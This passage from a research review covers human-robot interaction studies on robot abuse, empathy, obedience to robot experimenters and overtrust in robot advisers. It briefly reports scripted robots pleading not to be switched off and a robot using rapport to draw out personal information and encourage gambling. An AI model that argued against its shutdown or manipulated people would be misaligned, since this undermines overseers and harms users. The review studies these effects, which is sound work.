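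The experiment also had practical problems. The researchers had planned to time how long people hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of participants, according to *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008). They also added gender to the analysis after noticing that women and men seemed to destroy the robots differently, which left only five to nine people in each group.

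Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* describes a more informative test. Participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot, so sparing it meant more boredom. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds, they chose the boring task. This is a researcher's account for the general public, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

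### A story about the machine

What people are told about a machine may also change how they treat it. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. Some first read that its name was Frank, that it liked to play and that its favourite colour was red. Others read about a nameless "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. The rest read nothing. In each group, the toy moved for some people and stayed still for others.

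People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting the toy when it was introduced with a story that named it Frank, 6.1 seconds when the story gave it no name, and 3.5 seconds when there was no story. The story therefore increased hesitation even without a name. Movement made no significant difference, with averages of 4.8 seconds for the moving toy and 5.1 seconds for the still one.

The evidence for the stories' overall effect is weak. Darling and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Two-tailed tests would have given about 0.09. The effect was much clearer when the toy stayed still, where people hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one, but the researchers examined that comparison only after running their main tests.

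Darling and colleagues have better evidence that empathy contributed to the delay. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for an average of 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for low scorers. Among people who saw the still toy, higher scores went with longer hesitation only if they had read a story. However, anyone who refused to strike the toy was scored as one second slower than the slowest person who struck it, so the averages combine delay with refusal.

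### In the room or on a screen

Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, tested the effect of co-presence using Nao, the humanoid robot that Horstmann's participants also met. Thirty-nine people played Sudoku with the physical robot, an animated copy on a screen, or a copy shown on live video of the real table. A hidden operator controlled all three with the same software, so their voices and movements were closely matched. After about five minutes the robot began to jerk and stutter. It later said it had a virus and was worried about losing its memory. A bored-looking researcher then came in and reset it.

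On an empathy questionnaire scored from 24 to 120, people averaged 66 for the physical robot, 56 for the copy on the table and 55 for the one on the screen. The 95% interval for the difference between the physical and on-screen robots is about 2 to 20 points. Another 12 people played with a physical robot that never malfunctioned or lost its memory, and they averaged 55, the same as people who watched the on-screen robot lose its memory.

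The physical robot made motor noise and took up more of people's field of view, so physical presence was not the only difference. The average of 66 also appears to come from the same 12 people in both comparisons, so both results could be due to those people being unusually sympathetic.

*What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?* (2013) also reports more empathy for a physically embodied robot than for a disembodied one. This may be because a physical body increases social presence, as Lee, Jung and colleagues found in *Are physically embodied social agents better than disembodied social agents?*. The source of the emotions also mattered in the 2013 paper's other experiment, where people empathised more with a robot that conveyed a distant person's emotions than with one that expressed its own.

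Seo's participants watched someone else reset the robot and had no decision to make, so these findings do not show that people are more likely to spare a robot that is in the room with them.

### Humanlike and machinelike bodies

None of the comparisons between humanlike and machinelike robots involved harming a real robot. Darling and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Riek and colleagues showed people videos of humans mistreating robots that ranged from mechanical to humanoid. When asked how sorry they felt for each robot and which they would save in an earthquake, participants favoured the humanoids. Sympathy may explain this, but humanoids also look more expensive to replace, which could be another reason to save them.

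*What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary of research by Sari Nijssen and colleagues, reports that people found it harder to decide whether to sacrifice a robot to save anonymous humans when the robot seemed more human. They were less likely to sacrifice it when the researchers presented it as having thoughts, pain and emotions. Presenting the robot this way is more like telling one of Darling's stories about it than changing its face.

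People mention both looks and behaviour when they explain their reactions. In the mallet interviews, Riddoch and Cross found that nine of the 16 people who felt a connection to Pepper brought up their short conversation with it about a shopping list. Others mentioned its big eyes or childlike appearance. Everyone had met the same robot, so the interviews can't show how people would have felt about a plain box that asked the same questions.

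### Which factor has the best evidence?

| What varied | Study | Effect on feelings | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility, voice and protest together | Slater and colleagues | More signs of stress | 6 of 23 stopped early, against 0 of 11 |
| Co-presence | Seo and colleagues | Empathy of 66, against 55 on a screen | Not tested |
| Human-likeness | Riek and colleagues | More sympathy for humanoids | Imagined rescue only |
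| Story | Darling and colleagues | Not compared | About 2 seconds more hesitation |
| Competence | Bartneck and colleagues (hammer) | Not compared | 3.4 hits, against 9.6 |
| Pitiful sounds | Radboud University | More pity | Most chose a boring task over shaking the robot |
| Plea to stay on | Horstmann and colleagues | Not compared | 30% left the robot on, against 2% |

The strongest causal evidence that behaviour matters comes from Horstmann's switch-off experiment, in which people made a real decision about whether to switch off the same robot when it either pleaded or kept quiet. The Radboud test also supports this, with a different robot and a different act. The evidence that stories about a robot matter is the next strongest, but the effect Darling found was a delay of a few seconds.

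There is reasonable evidence that a robot's physical presence affects empathy, but none here that it affects whether people spare the robot. The evidence on human-likeness is the weakest, because none of these experiments compared people's willingness to harm humanlike and machinelike robots. Appearance could therefore still matter a great deal. A face might also make a plea more convincing, and testing each factor separately would miss that part of the effect.

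### Feeling bad and doing it anyway

People are often distressed about hurting a machine but do it anyway. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) asked 20 people to give electric shocks to a robot that showed emotions on its face, shook its arms and said things like "Please, please stop". Participants showed compassion for it, but all 20 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's experiment, 40% did so when the human learner was in the same room. From this comparison, *Robot Abuse* concludes that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing humans.

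That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on comparing Dutch university students and staff with Americans tested more than 40 years earlier. With only 20 people, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17%. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with androids and mechanical-looking robots, which would have tested the effect of appearance directly.

The experimenters' instructions could explain why six of 23 people stopped giving shocks to the virtual woman in Slater's experiment, while nobody stopped giving them to the robot in Bartneck's. Slater's experimenter reminded hesitant participants that they could stop whenever they wanted, whereas Bartneck's urged them up to three times to continue. The two experiments therefore don't show that people are more merciful to a virtual woman than to a robot.

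Some people try to help without disobeying. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues put 40 people through a later virtual version of Milgram's task. According to Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, 85% completed it despite measurable stress, and participants hinted at the right answers by saying them more loudly. People who identified more with the science of the study took longer to press the shock button but were less stressed, so hesitation isn't a reliable sign of distress.

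In Riddoch and Cross's mallet study, too, only three of the 65 participants refused to hit Pepper. Twenty-four described a conflict, such as knowing it was a machine but feeling upset or anxious about hitting it.

Bystanders' feelings and actions can differ. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse*, varied how a robot reacted when someone mistreated it in front of a participant. People reported the most distress when the robot briefly shut down. More people said they had intervened when it reacted emotionally than when it was indifferent, but more actually moved the robot in response to the abuse when it was indifferent.

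## Do people obey robots, and do they obey humanlike ones more?

Many people will follow a robot's orders even when they would rather stop, though usually fewer than would obey a human in the same role. The experiments that compared humanlike robots with machinelike ones found no difference in obedience, but they were small, and none used a robot that could pass for a person.

In most of these studies the robot takes the role of Milgram's experimenter and urges people to continue when they want to stop.

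### Boring work

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) gave participants a task meant to be unpleasant but harmless: changing the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000. Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they liked. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for some participants and Nao, the small humanoid with a childlike voice from the switch-off experiments, for the others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator controlled Nao from the next room.

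Participants who tried to quit heard up to four increasingly firm replies, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant still insisted on quitting after the fourth reply. When a human was in charge, 86% of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when the robot was in charge. These percentages would fit groups of only 14 people with the human and 13 with the robot. If those were the group sizes, the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 65 percentage points, so the human almost certainly had more authority, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

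*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes how participants argued with the robot, proposed compromises and reminded it that they were free to leave. Many then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken but had carried on anyway.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the comparison with the larger Pepper robot and found a smaller gap, with 63% obeying the robot and 75% obeying the human. An experiment would need roughly 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, so the true difference could be considerably larger or smaller. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Someone who stays but puts in less effort counts as obedient, so obedience rates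 may understate how much people resist.

### Orders to hurt someone

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had either a professor or a robot tell people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The shocks were again fake. Ethical limits now restrict such studies to the first ten buttons, or 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum (Science in Poland, *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*).

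Eighteen of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8. Grzyb and colleagues conclude that it made no difference who gave the orders.

Identical results in two small groups do not show that the robot and the professor have equal authority. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in obedience runs from about 21 percentage points in the professor's favour to 21 points in the robot's. Even if only 12 of the 20 people had obeyed the robot, the difference from the professor's 18 would not have been significant on a standard exact test. The short procedure also makes a difference harder to detect, because when nearly everyone obeys either authority, obedience to one cannot be much higher than to the other.

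The result for the robot on its own is more informative. Eighteen of 20 people obeyed it, which implies that at least about 70% of similar people would obey a robot in this situation, a high rate for an order to hurt somebody.

### Embarrassing requests

Two experiments with embarrassing tasks also found that people obeyed machines about as much as humans. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019), 60 women took instructions over video chat from either a woman or an animated female character. The 18 tasks began with writing down rhymes and went on to imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. The animated character had as much authority as the woman, and about 45% of participants completed every task. The paper also describes a 2017 experiment by Menne, in which 76% of people carried out all of a Nao robot's embarrassing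 orders and 77% carried out all of a human's.

People obeyed the human more than the robot when the work was long and dull, but they obeyed the human and the character about equally when each order took a few seconds. One possible reason is that someone told to tear a page out of a book decides on the spot, while someone who has been renaming files for half an hour has had time to notice that the robot can't do anything to them. Another is that the human in Schneeberger's experiment appeared only on a screen, which may have weakened her authority. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of task with the same robot and the same human.

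### Does a humanlike body add authority?

The Manitoba group went on to test other bodies with the file-renaming task. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), 46% of people obeyed the Nao, 38% a disc-shaped robot, and 50% a computer server with lights and sounds. The researchers found no effect of embodiment. The groups were again small. An earlier paper from the series had 32 participants across its three robots. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a 20-point rise or fall in obedience caused by a humanlike body.

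In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), sixty civilians searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach named Alex gave them feedback. They were supposed to practise until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist. The first four times someone pressed the button to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, finally calling it "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session. Haring and colleagues measured the time from the first press to the fifth, which can pick up smaller differences in obedience.

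Alex was a woman, a Nao robot, or a Roomba cleaning robot with a printed shell and a webcam on top. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how human a robot looks, the Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba about 0.4. Both robots spoke with the same synthetic voice and followed the same script, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of appearance.

The second experiment used 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall that scores 27 on the same scale. The table gives the average number of seconds people kept practising after they first asked to stop.

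| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,292 | 1,656 |
| Nao | 574 | 527 |
| Modified Roomba | 588 | 685 |
| Baxter | Not used | 469 |

The human coach kept people working about 12 minutes longer than the robots did in the first experiment and 18 minutes longer in the second. The robots did not differ significantly in either experiment. If we roughly pool the two experiments, the 95% interval for the effect of replacing the Roomba with the Nao runs from about 270 seconds less practice to 75 seconds more. A moderately humanlike body might therefore add a minute or so of practice, but it is unlikely to add several.

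The cadets had trained in a culture that emphasises following orders, yet they didn't obey the robots for longer than the civilians did. They obeyed the human for longer on average, perhaps partly because of rank. The human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the Academy's participant pool were first-year cadets.

It is less clear how much of the nine or ten minutes people spent practising with the robots was obedience. Haring and colleagues had no group that practised without a coach, so some people might have gone on for a while anyway. The coach's prompts also contained information, such as "Your performance could be improved." Someone who believed that was taking advice about a difficult test rather than giving in to pressure. People kept searching as carefully for the robots as for the human, unlike participants in Maj and colleagues' study, who worked worse for Pepper. That fits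 the idea that they were practising for their own benefit.

The larger problem is that these experiments covered only the lower half of the human-likeness scale. Haring and colleagues point out that Geminoid, an android built to resemble a real person, scores about 93. The human coach differed from the Nao in face, voice and body, and also in being a person, so the large gap between them could mean that human-likeness matters only when it is nearly complete. It could equally mean that people obey other people, and that a more realistic appearance would not make them obey a robot more. Schneeberger's animated woman did as well as a real one, which might support the first explanation, but Menne's Nao, which looks like a toy, also did as well as a human on embarrassing tasks.

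A humanlike form seems to affect how people feel about obeying. Schneeberger and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to undress for a supposed medical examination were more ashamed in front of a humanoid robot than in front of a technical box. A face could therefore make people less willing to follow an intimate instruction.

#### Taller robots

People complied more with a short robot than a tall one in *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), although they tend to defer to taller humans. There was also no sign that Baxter's size gave it more authority. The robot in the 2025 study was a service table on wheels, either 95 or 132 centimetres tall, with no face or voice. After a researcher told students that the experiment was over and left the room, the table rolled in with a tablet inviting them to answer 300 more questions. The 22 students who met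 the short table answered an average of 133 questions, and the 22 who met the tall one averaged 81.

The p-value was 0.05, right at the usual threshold, and nearly as many students picked up the tablet from the tall table (15) as from the short one (17). The result needs replication before designers rely on it. Students also felt more discomfort with the tall table, and Faber and colleagues suggest that people may comply with a robot because they find it cute or pleasant, not because it seems powerful. If so, making a robot small and harmless-looking to avoid intimidating people may also make its requests harder to refuse.

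### In the room or on a screen

The evidence that a robot's physical presence increases compliance is better than the evidence that its looks do, though still mixed. Half of Haring's civilians had their coach in the room, and the other half saw it on live video from another room. On average, the first group kept practising for 936 seconds and the second for 700. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to eight minutes. The p-value was 0.054, or 0.047 after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop. These averages include people who had a human coach, so they do not measure the effect of a robot's presence alone. The number of images people examined did not differ significantly between the two groups.

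In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011), a humanoid robot asked people to move books around, then made the odd request that they throw some in the bin. People readily cooperated with the ordinary requests whether the robot was in the room or on live video, but they were more likely to throw the books away when it was in the room.

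The difference between the video and the physically present robot remained when Bainbridge and colleagues added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clearer. This suggests that the difference did not arise because people watching the video could not tell what the robot was pointing at. Presence seems to have mattered when people had a reason to refuse, which is also when it matters for oversight.

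In an experiment by Dolinski, one of the researchers behind the Polish robot study, people also obeyed a human experimenter more when the experimenter was in the room. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen. It reports the direction of each study's results but no pooled estimate, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

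Holbrook's drone-warfare experiment, by contrast, found that a robot's physical presence had no effect on how often people deferred to its opinion. The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. Holbrook's participants had to judge what was true, and being nearby doesn't make a robot's opinion better informed. Bainbridge's participants already knew that books don't belong in the bin, and had to decide whether to refuse a robot standing in front of them.

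### Are people obeying the robot or the researcher?

Chang, Rea and colleagues argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025) that the robots in the earlier obedience studies had no authority of their own. A human introduced them as experimenters or coaches, and people may have been obeying that human rather than the robots.

This would explain why it made so little difference whether the robot was a Nao, a disc or a computer server, since the same university backed all three. Cormier and colleagues noticed signs of this and wrote of a possible "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". People often show little respect for robots without such backing. Chang and colleagues cite people ignoring a robot that asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, and children abusing other robots.

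In an extreme case of borrowed authority, an android that looked like a famous professor made increasingly improper requests, including one to shred documents. Most participants hesitated because they could see that the requests were wrong, but then obeyed. Chang and colleagues note that the effect depended on people knowing about the professor's achievements. So although the android is far more humanlike than a Nao, the experiment can't separate the effect of its realistic face from the effect of the professor's reputation.

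Authority borrowed from the experimenter can't explain why people obey humans more, though. In Haring's study, the same experimenter introduced the human and robot coaches in the same way, and the coaches used the same script, yet people worked more than twice as long for the human. Haring and colleagues suggest that robots trigger the social norms behind compliance less strongly than humans do. Some participants also complained that the coach's feedback was unhelpful, and people may forgive that more easily in a person than in a machine.

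Two other results fit poorly with the explanation that people are really obeying the person behind the robot. Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared a robot that seemed to act by itself with one that a person controlled remotely. If the explanation were right, making that person more obvious should have increased obedience, but the researchers found no effect. Their groups were small, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. In a 2018 experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a robot acting as a guard at a building's exit directed people to another way out. About 60% complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any authority. They may still have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

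In a direct test, a robot and a researcher would give people conflicting instructions. The switch-off experiment by Őrsi and colleagues comes closest, because the robot's plea contradicted the experimenter's instruction to switch it off. Everyone who had held back switched the robot off once the experimenter reassured them.

Giving a robot formal power may reduce its influence. Faber and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people followed a robot's suggestions more when it acted as a peer than as an authority figure.

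Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of a Pepper robot guiding a museum visitor. One version chatted freely, paused for varying lengths before replying, and seemed to know what the visitor was doing without looking. The other gave short, prompt answers. Participants then imagined being the visitor and decided whether to grant each of four requests, such as donating money to robot research. They agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the chatty robot and 3.42 from the plain one, although they rated the chatty robot as having less authority.

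The effect on compliance is tiny, and saying yes to a video takes only a few seconds. Still, attitude and action again moved in opposite directions. People may go along with a machine because the conversation is pleasant, without thinking it is in charge.

### Winning trust before asking

A robot can also gain compliance by being useful first. *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) studied whether a robot could use social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing private information or taking risks. Participants met iCub, a child-sized humanoid, which asked them personal questions and then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt. At the end, iCub encouraged them to gamble the money they had won.

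In a treasure hunt where the robot iCub gave clues, people tended to build rapport with it. They disclosed sensitive information, followed its suggestions and gambled. This is worrying because iCub never had to give an order, so someone wary of a bossy machine would have had no orders to resist. But the findings do not show that its face or body was responsible. Its clues were good, and people who had just found the treasure with the help of text messages might have been persuaded to gamble as well.

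## Does a humanlike adviser make people miss its mistakes?

People follow wrong advice even from machines with no face or voice, and a humanlike form seems to make them little more likely to do so. In the best direct comparison, a simulated drone mission, people changed their answer 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid gave a different answer and 65.1% of the time when a text box did.

The robot coaches and experimenters in the obedience studies insisted that people carry on. People can ignore an adviser without an argument because it doesn't insist, so the main danger is that they will believe it when it is wrong.

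### Wrong advice from faceless aids

The classic evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid that was usually right and some without. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, missing events that it failed to flag. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these two kinds of error, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

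*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar tendency with AI. In three experiments, people relied too heavily on a biased system's recommendations. When the researchers took the system away in the third experiment, people did not make fewer errors, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. Removing a faulty adviser may therefore not undo its influence straight away.

To show that a humanlike form makes people miss more of an adviser's mistakes, an experiment has to compare a humanlike adviser with a plainer one that gives the same advice.

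### Random advice in a drone simulation

Holbrook and colleagues made such a comparison in the second of their two drone-warfare experiments. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, people then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and people said which symbol had marked it and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed, people answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

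The robot warned people that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed with them half the time, regardless of who was right. Nobody found out during the task whether an answer was correct.

| | Experiment 1 (135 students) | Experiment 2 (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
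| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's advice contained no information, so people would have done better to ignore it. In the first experiment, accuracy stayed at about 72% when the robot agreed, but fell to 53.8% in the half of trials where it disagreed. Overall accuracy was about 63%, nine points lower than with no adviser. The decisions to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, people went against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

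Participants did not defer to the robot blindly, though. If people in the first experiment were initially as accurate when the robot disagreed as when it agreed, the figures imply that they changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones after it disagreed. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

The averages from the second experiment are harder to reconcile. People who start with 65% accuracy and switch answers 67.3% of the time, regardless of whether they were right, should end up at about 45%. Accuracy fell to 41.3%, even though the researchers found that people were less likely to switch when their first answer was right. Both findings could be true if initial accuracy was above 75% on the trials where the robot disagreed, but it is not obvious why it would have been.

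#### Was it unreasonable to switch?

When there are only two possible answers, a person who thinks the robot is right more often than they are themselves should switch whenever it disagrees. Participants in the second experiment did think this, rating the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. People who switched had also been less confident in their first answer than people who kept theirs (49 versus 66 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment).

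The robot's frequent disagreement was only a weak clue that something was wrong. A person who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a 90%-accurate robot in about a third of trials, not half. But someone who believes they are only guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree with them half the time. Over 12 trials, the difference between four disagreements and six is also easy to miss.

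These people relied too much on the robot, but they had no good way to discover its errors. Their mistake was assuming, without evidence, that it was better at the task than they were.

### How much did the form add?

In the first experiment, people rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent than its projection (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5), but they did not defer to it more. The second experiment compared three advisers, all shown on a computer screen. One was the animated humanoid, with its facial expressions and gestures. Another was a motionless device with cameras, which made the same remarks in the same voice. The third was the same device, but during the task it gave its opinion only in a text box.

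| Adviser | Changed answer when it disagreed | Rated anthropomorphism (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Talking device | 68.9% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Device with text box | 65.1% | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Across all three forms of adviser, people changed 67.3% of their answers when the adviser disagreed with them and 2.2% otherwise, a difference of 65 percentage points. Replacing the text box with a talking humanoid added 2.8 points, so disagreement had about 23 times the effect of the adviser's form. The humanoid had slightly less effect than the talking device, which suggests that any advantage over the text box came from its conversation rather than its face or body.

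The differences between forms are also uncertain. Each person faced six disagreements with the adviser, for a total of about 876 cases with the humanoid and 828 with the text box. If every case were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 percentage points fewer changed answers with the humanoid than with the text box to 7 points more. The true interval is wider because answers from the same person tend to be alike. However, Holbrook and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of form in a model that accounts for this similarity and for whether people's first answers were right. Even a 7-point effect would be about a ninth of the effect of the advice.

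A small effect can matter when many people use a system. Based on the figures above, people would change their answers 28 more times per 1,000 disagreements with the humanoid than with the text box, and in this task most of those changes would be for the worse.

The experiment may also understate the effect of form. The device with the text box had explained the task aloud, so everyone had heard their adviser speak. The humanoid was visibly a robot, and people rated it only 0.3 points higher for anthropomorphism than the text-box device. Nobody saw a convincing human face, so the experiment didn't test whether one would be far more persuasive.

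The adviser's form did change how confident people felt in their choices. Those who stuck to their answer lost 10.6 points of confidence when the humanoid disagreed and 7.1 when the text-box device did. Those who switched gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text-box device. People apparently found it a little less comfortable to hold out against the humanoid, but switching to its answer also reassured them less.

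### Following a robot that has already failed

The drone experiments don't show whether people would stop following an adviser after seeing it make a mistake. Robinette, Li and colleagues tested this with a staged fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). A robot led each participant to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed poorly on the way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one. A hidden researcher controlled the robot.

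While participants sat in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed its directions rather than leaving through the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 13 people followed the robot even though it had just got lost, but with so few people the true rate could be as low as about 75%. The researchers then tested worse failures with small extra groups. In some groups, the robot broke down beforehand and an experimenter told people so. In others, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. R&D World gives Robinette's count for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves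 11 of 16 people in the extra groups who followed the robot. Robinette's remark in the institute's article that "all of the volunteers" followed it therefore fits only the main experiment.

People had some reason to follow the robot. The hallway they had come in through was full of smoke, and a robot that had taken a wrong turn on the way to a meeting might still know where the exits were. It also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so it was supposedly built for this situation. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure came to see it as an authority figure.

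The experiment does not show that the robot's form contributed to this, because every participant met the same brightly coloured machine and nobody received the same directions from a loudspeaker or a lit arrow. Faceless systems can also give dangerous directions in a real emergency. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that public-address announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks.

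Other people may matter more than the robot's design. Wagner describes another group's evacuation test in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Participants in the staged fire, by contrast, had no crowd to follow.

#### When people do stop following

People were much less forgiving in a virtual maze. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office building, with or without a robot guide. The robot went straight to the exit, took a roundabout route, or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. People then chose whether to use the robot in a second maze. Self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and people who no longer trusted it tended not to use it again.

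The maze and the fire differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. The robot in the maze failed at the same task people then had to choose it for again, whereas the robot in the fire had failed at something less important. People in the maze could also take their time, and they risked losing at most a bonus or a simulated life. Wagner argues that people fleeing a threat are tense, inattentive and easily influenced, so researchers can't assume that results from laboratories or simulations will apply to them. This is a reason to doubt that the maze results apply to fires, and equally that the fire results apply to someone calmly reading an assistant's answer about a tax return.

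The maze study also shows how easily people miss a robot's failure. Before the main experiments, the researchers tried several other faults but dropped them because people took too long to notice. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it repeatedly ran into a wall, they did not realise it was stuck.

#### Odd requests from a faulty robot

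People may also notice a robot's faults and go along with it anyway. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to have much effect on whether they did what it asked. Their willingness was affected by whether the results of the task could be undone.

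The robot made requests rather than giving advice, so the result is closer to the obedience studies than to the drone task. A person can doubt that a robot knows what it is doing and still go along with it, particularly in a laboratory, where someone has presumably approved its behaviour. People were sensitive to whether the results were irreversible, which suggests that they were still thinking about the consequences. As in the staged fire, the researchers varied how well the robot worked, not how human it looked.

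### Do more people follow a humanoid guide?

Some evidence suggests that human-likeness matters more in a crisis than it did in the drone task. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Colin Holbrook's laboratory, reports that people in virtual fires and shootings were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. It also mentions a study in which over half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. The profile doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference between robots, so this evidence can't outweigh the published drone results.

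Holbrook, Holman and colleagues published the design of one such study in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, and it fixes several weaknesses of the staged fire. Participants tour two university buildings in virtual reality with either a humanoid or a less humanlike robot. In the first building, the robot encourages them to wander off on their own and later tells them that they can use any exit, so that they don't assume the simulation requires them to follow it. In the second, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a gunman attacks, and the robot first recommends hiding and finally leads participants towards the shooter, past nearby exits that others have used to flee.

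In a third version, the robot announces that it is powering down and then does nothing. This shows what people do without advice, so the researchers can separate the effect of having a guide from the effect of the guide's form, as in the drone task.

The effect could plausibly be larger here. Holbrook and colleagues cite work suggesting that people anthropomorphise machines by reflex and need mental effort to stop. Frightened people have less of that effort to spare and more need for a companion. But fear might also make people accept any guidance, in which case a plain robot would sway them as much as a humanlike one.

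### Pooled results on ratings and behaviour

In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, human-likeness has clearer effects on what people think of robots than on how people behave. The broadest is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), in which Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. They found a medium positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured perceptions of the robot. They found no benefit for task performance, perceived safety or empathy. Humanlike features helped consistently only in social settings.

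A null result for task performance doesn't show whether people over-rely on a humanlike adviser. If a friendly face led people to accept more of the adviser's correct answers and more of its wrong ones, their overall score might not change. Pooled studies have also rarely used highly humanlike robots, so they provide little evidence about faces that could pass for real.

A robot's performance seems to matter more for trust than its appearance. Robinette and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which Hancock and colleagues reviewed 11 articles and found that trust was most strongly associated with the robot's performance. The correlation was 0.34, so performance accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trust.

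*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021) found that the effect of anthropomorphism on customers' intention to use a service robot depends on the robot's gender and the type of service, such as whether it deals with people's possessions or, like teaching, with their minds. However, intending to use a robot is different from accepting its mistakes.

### Why the studies disagree

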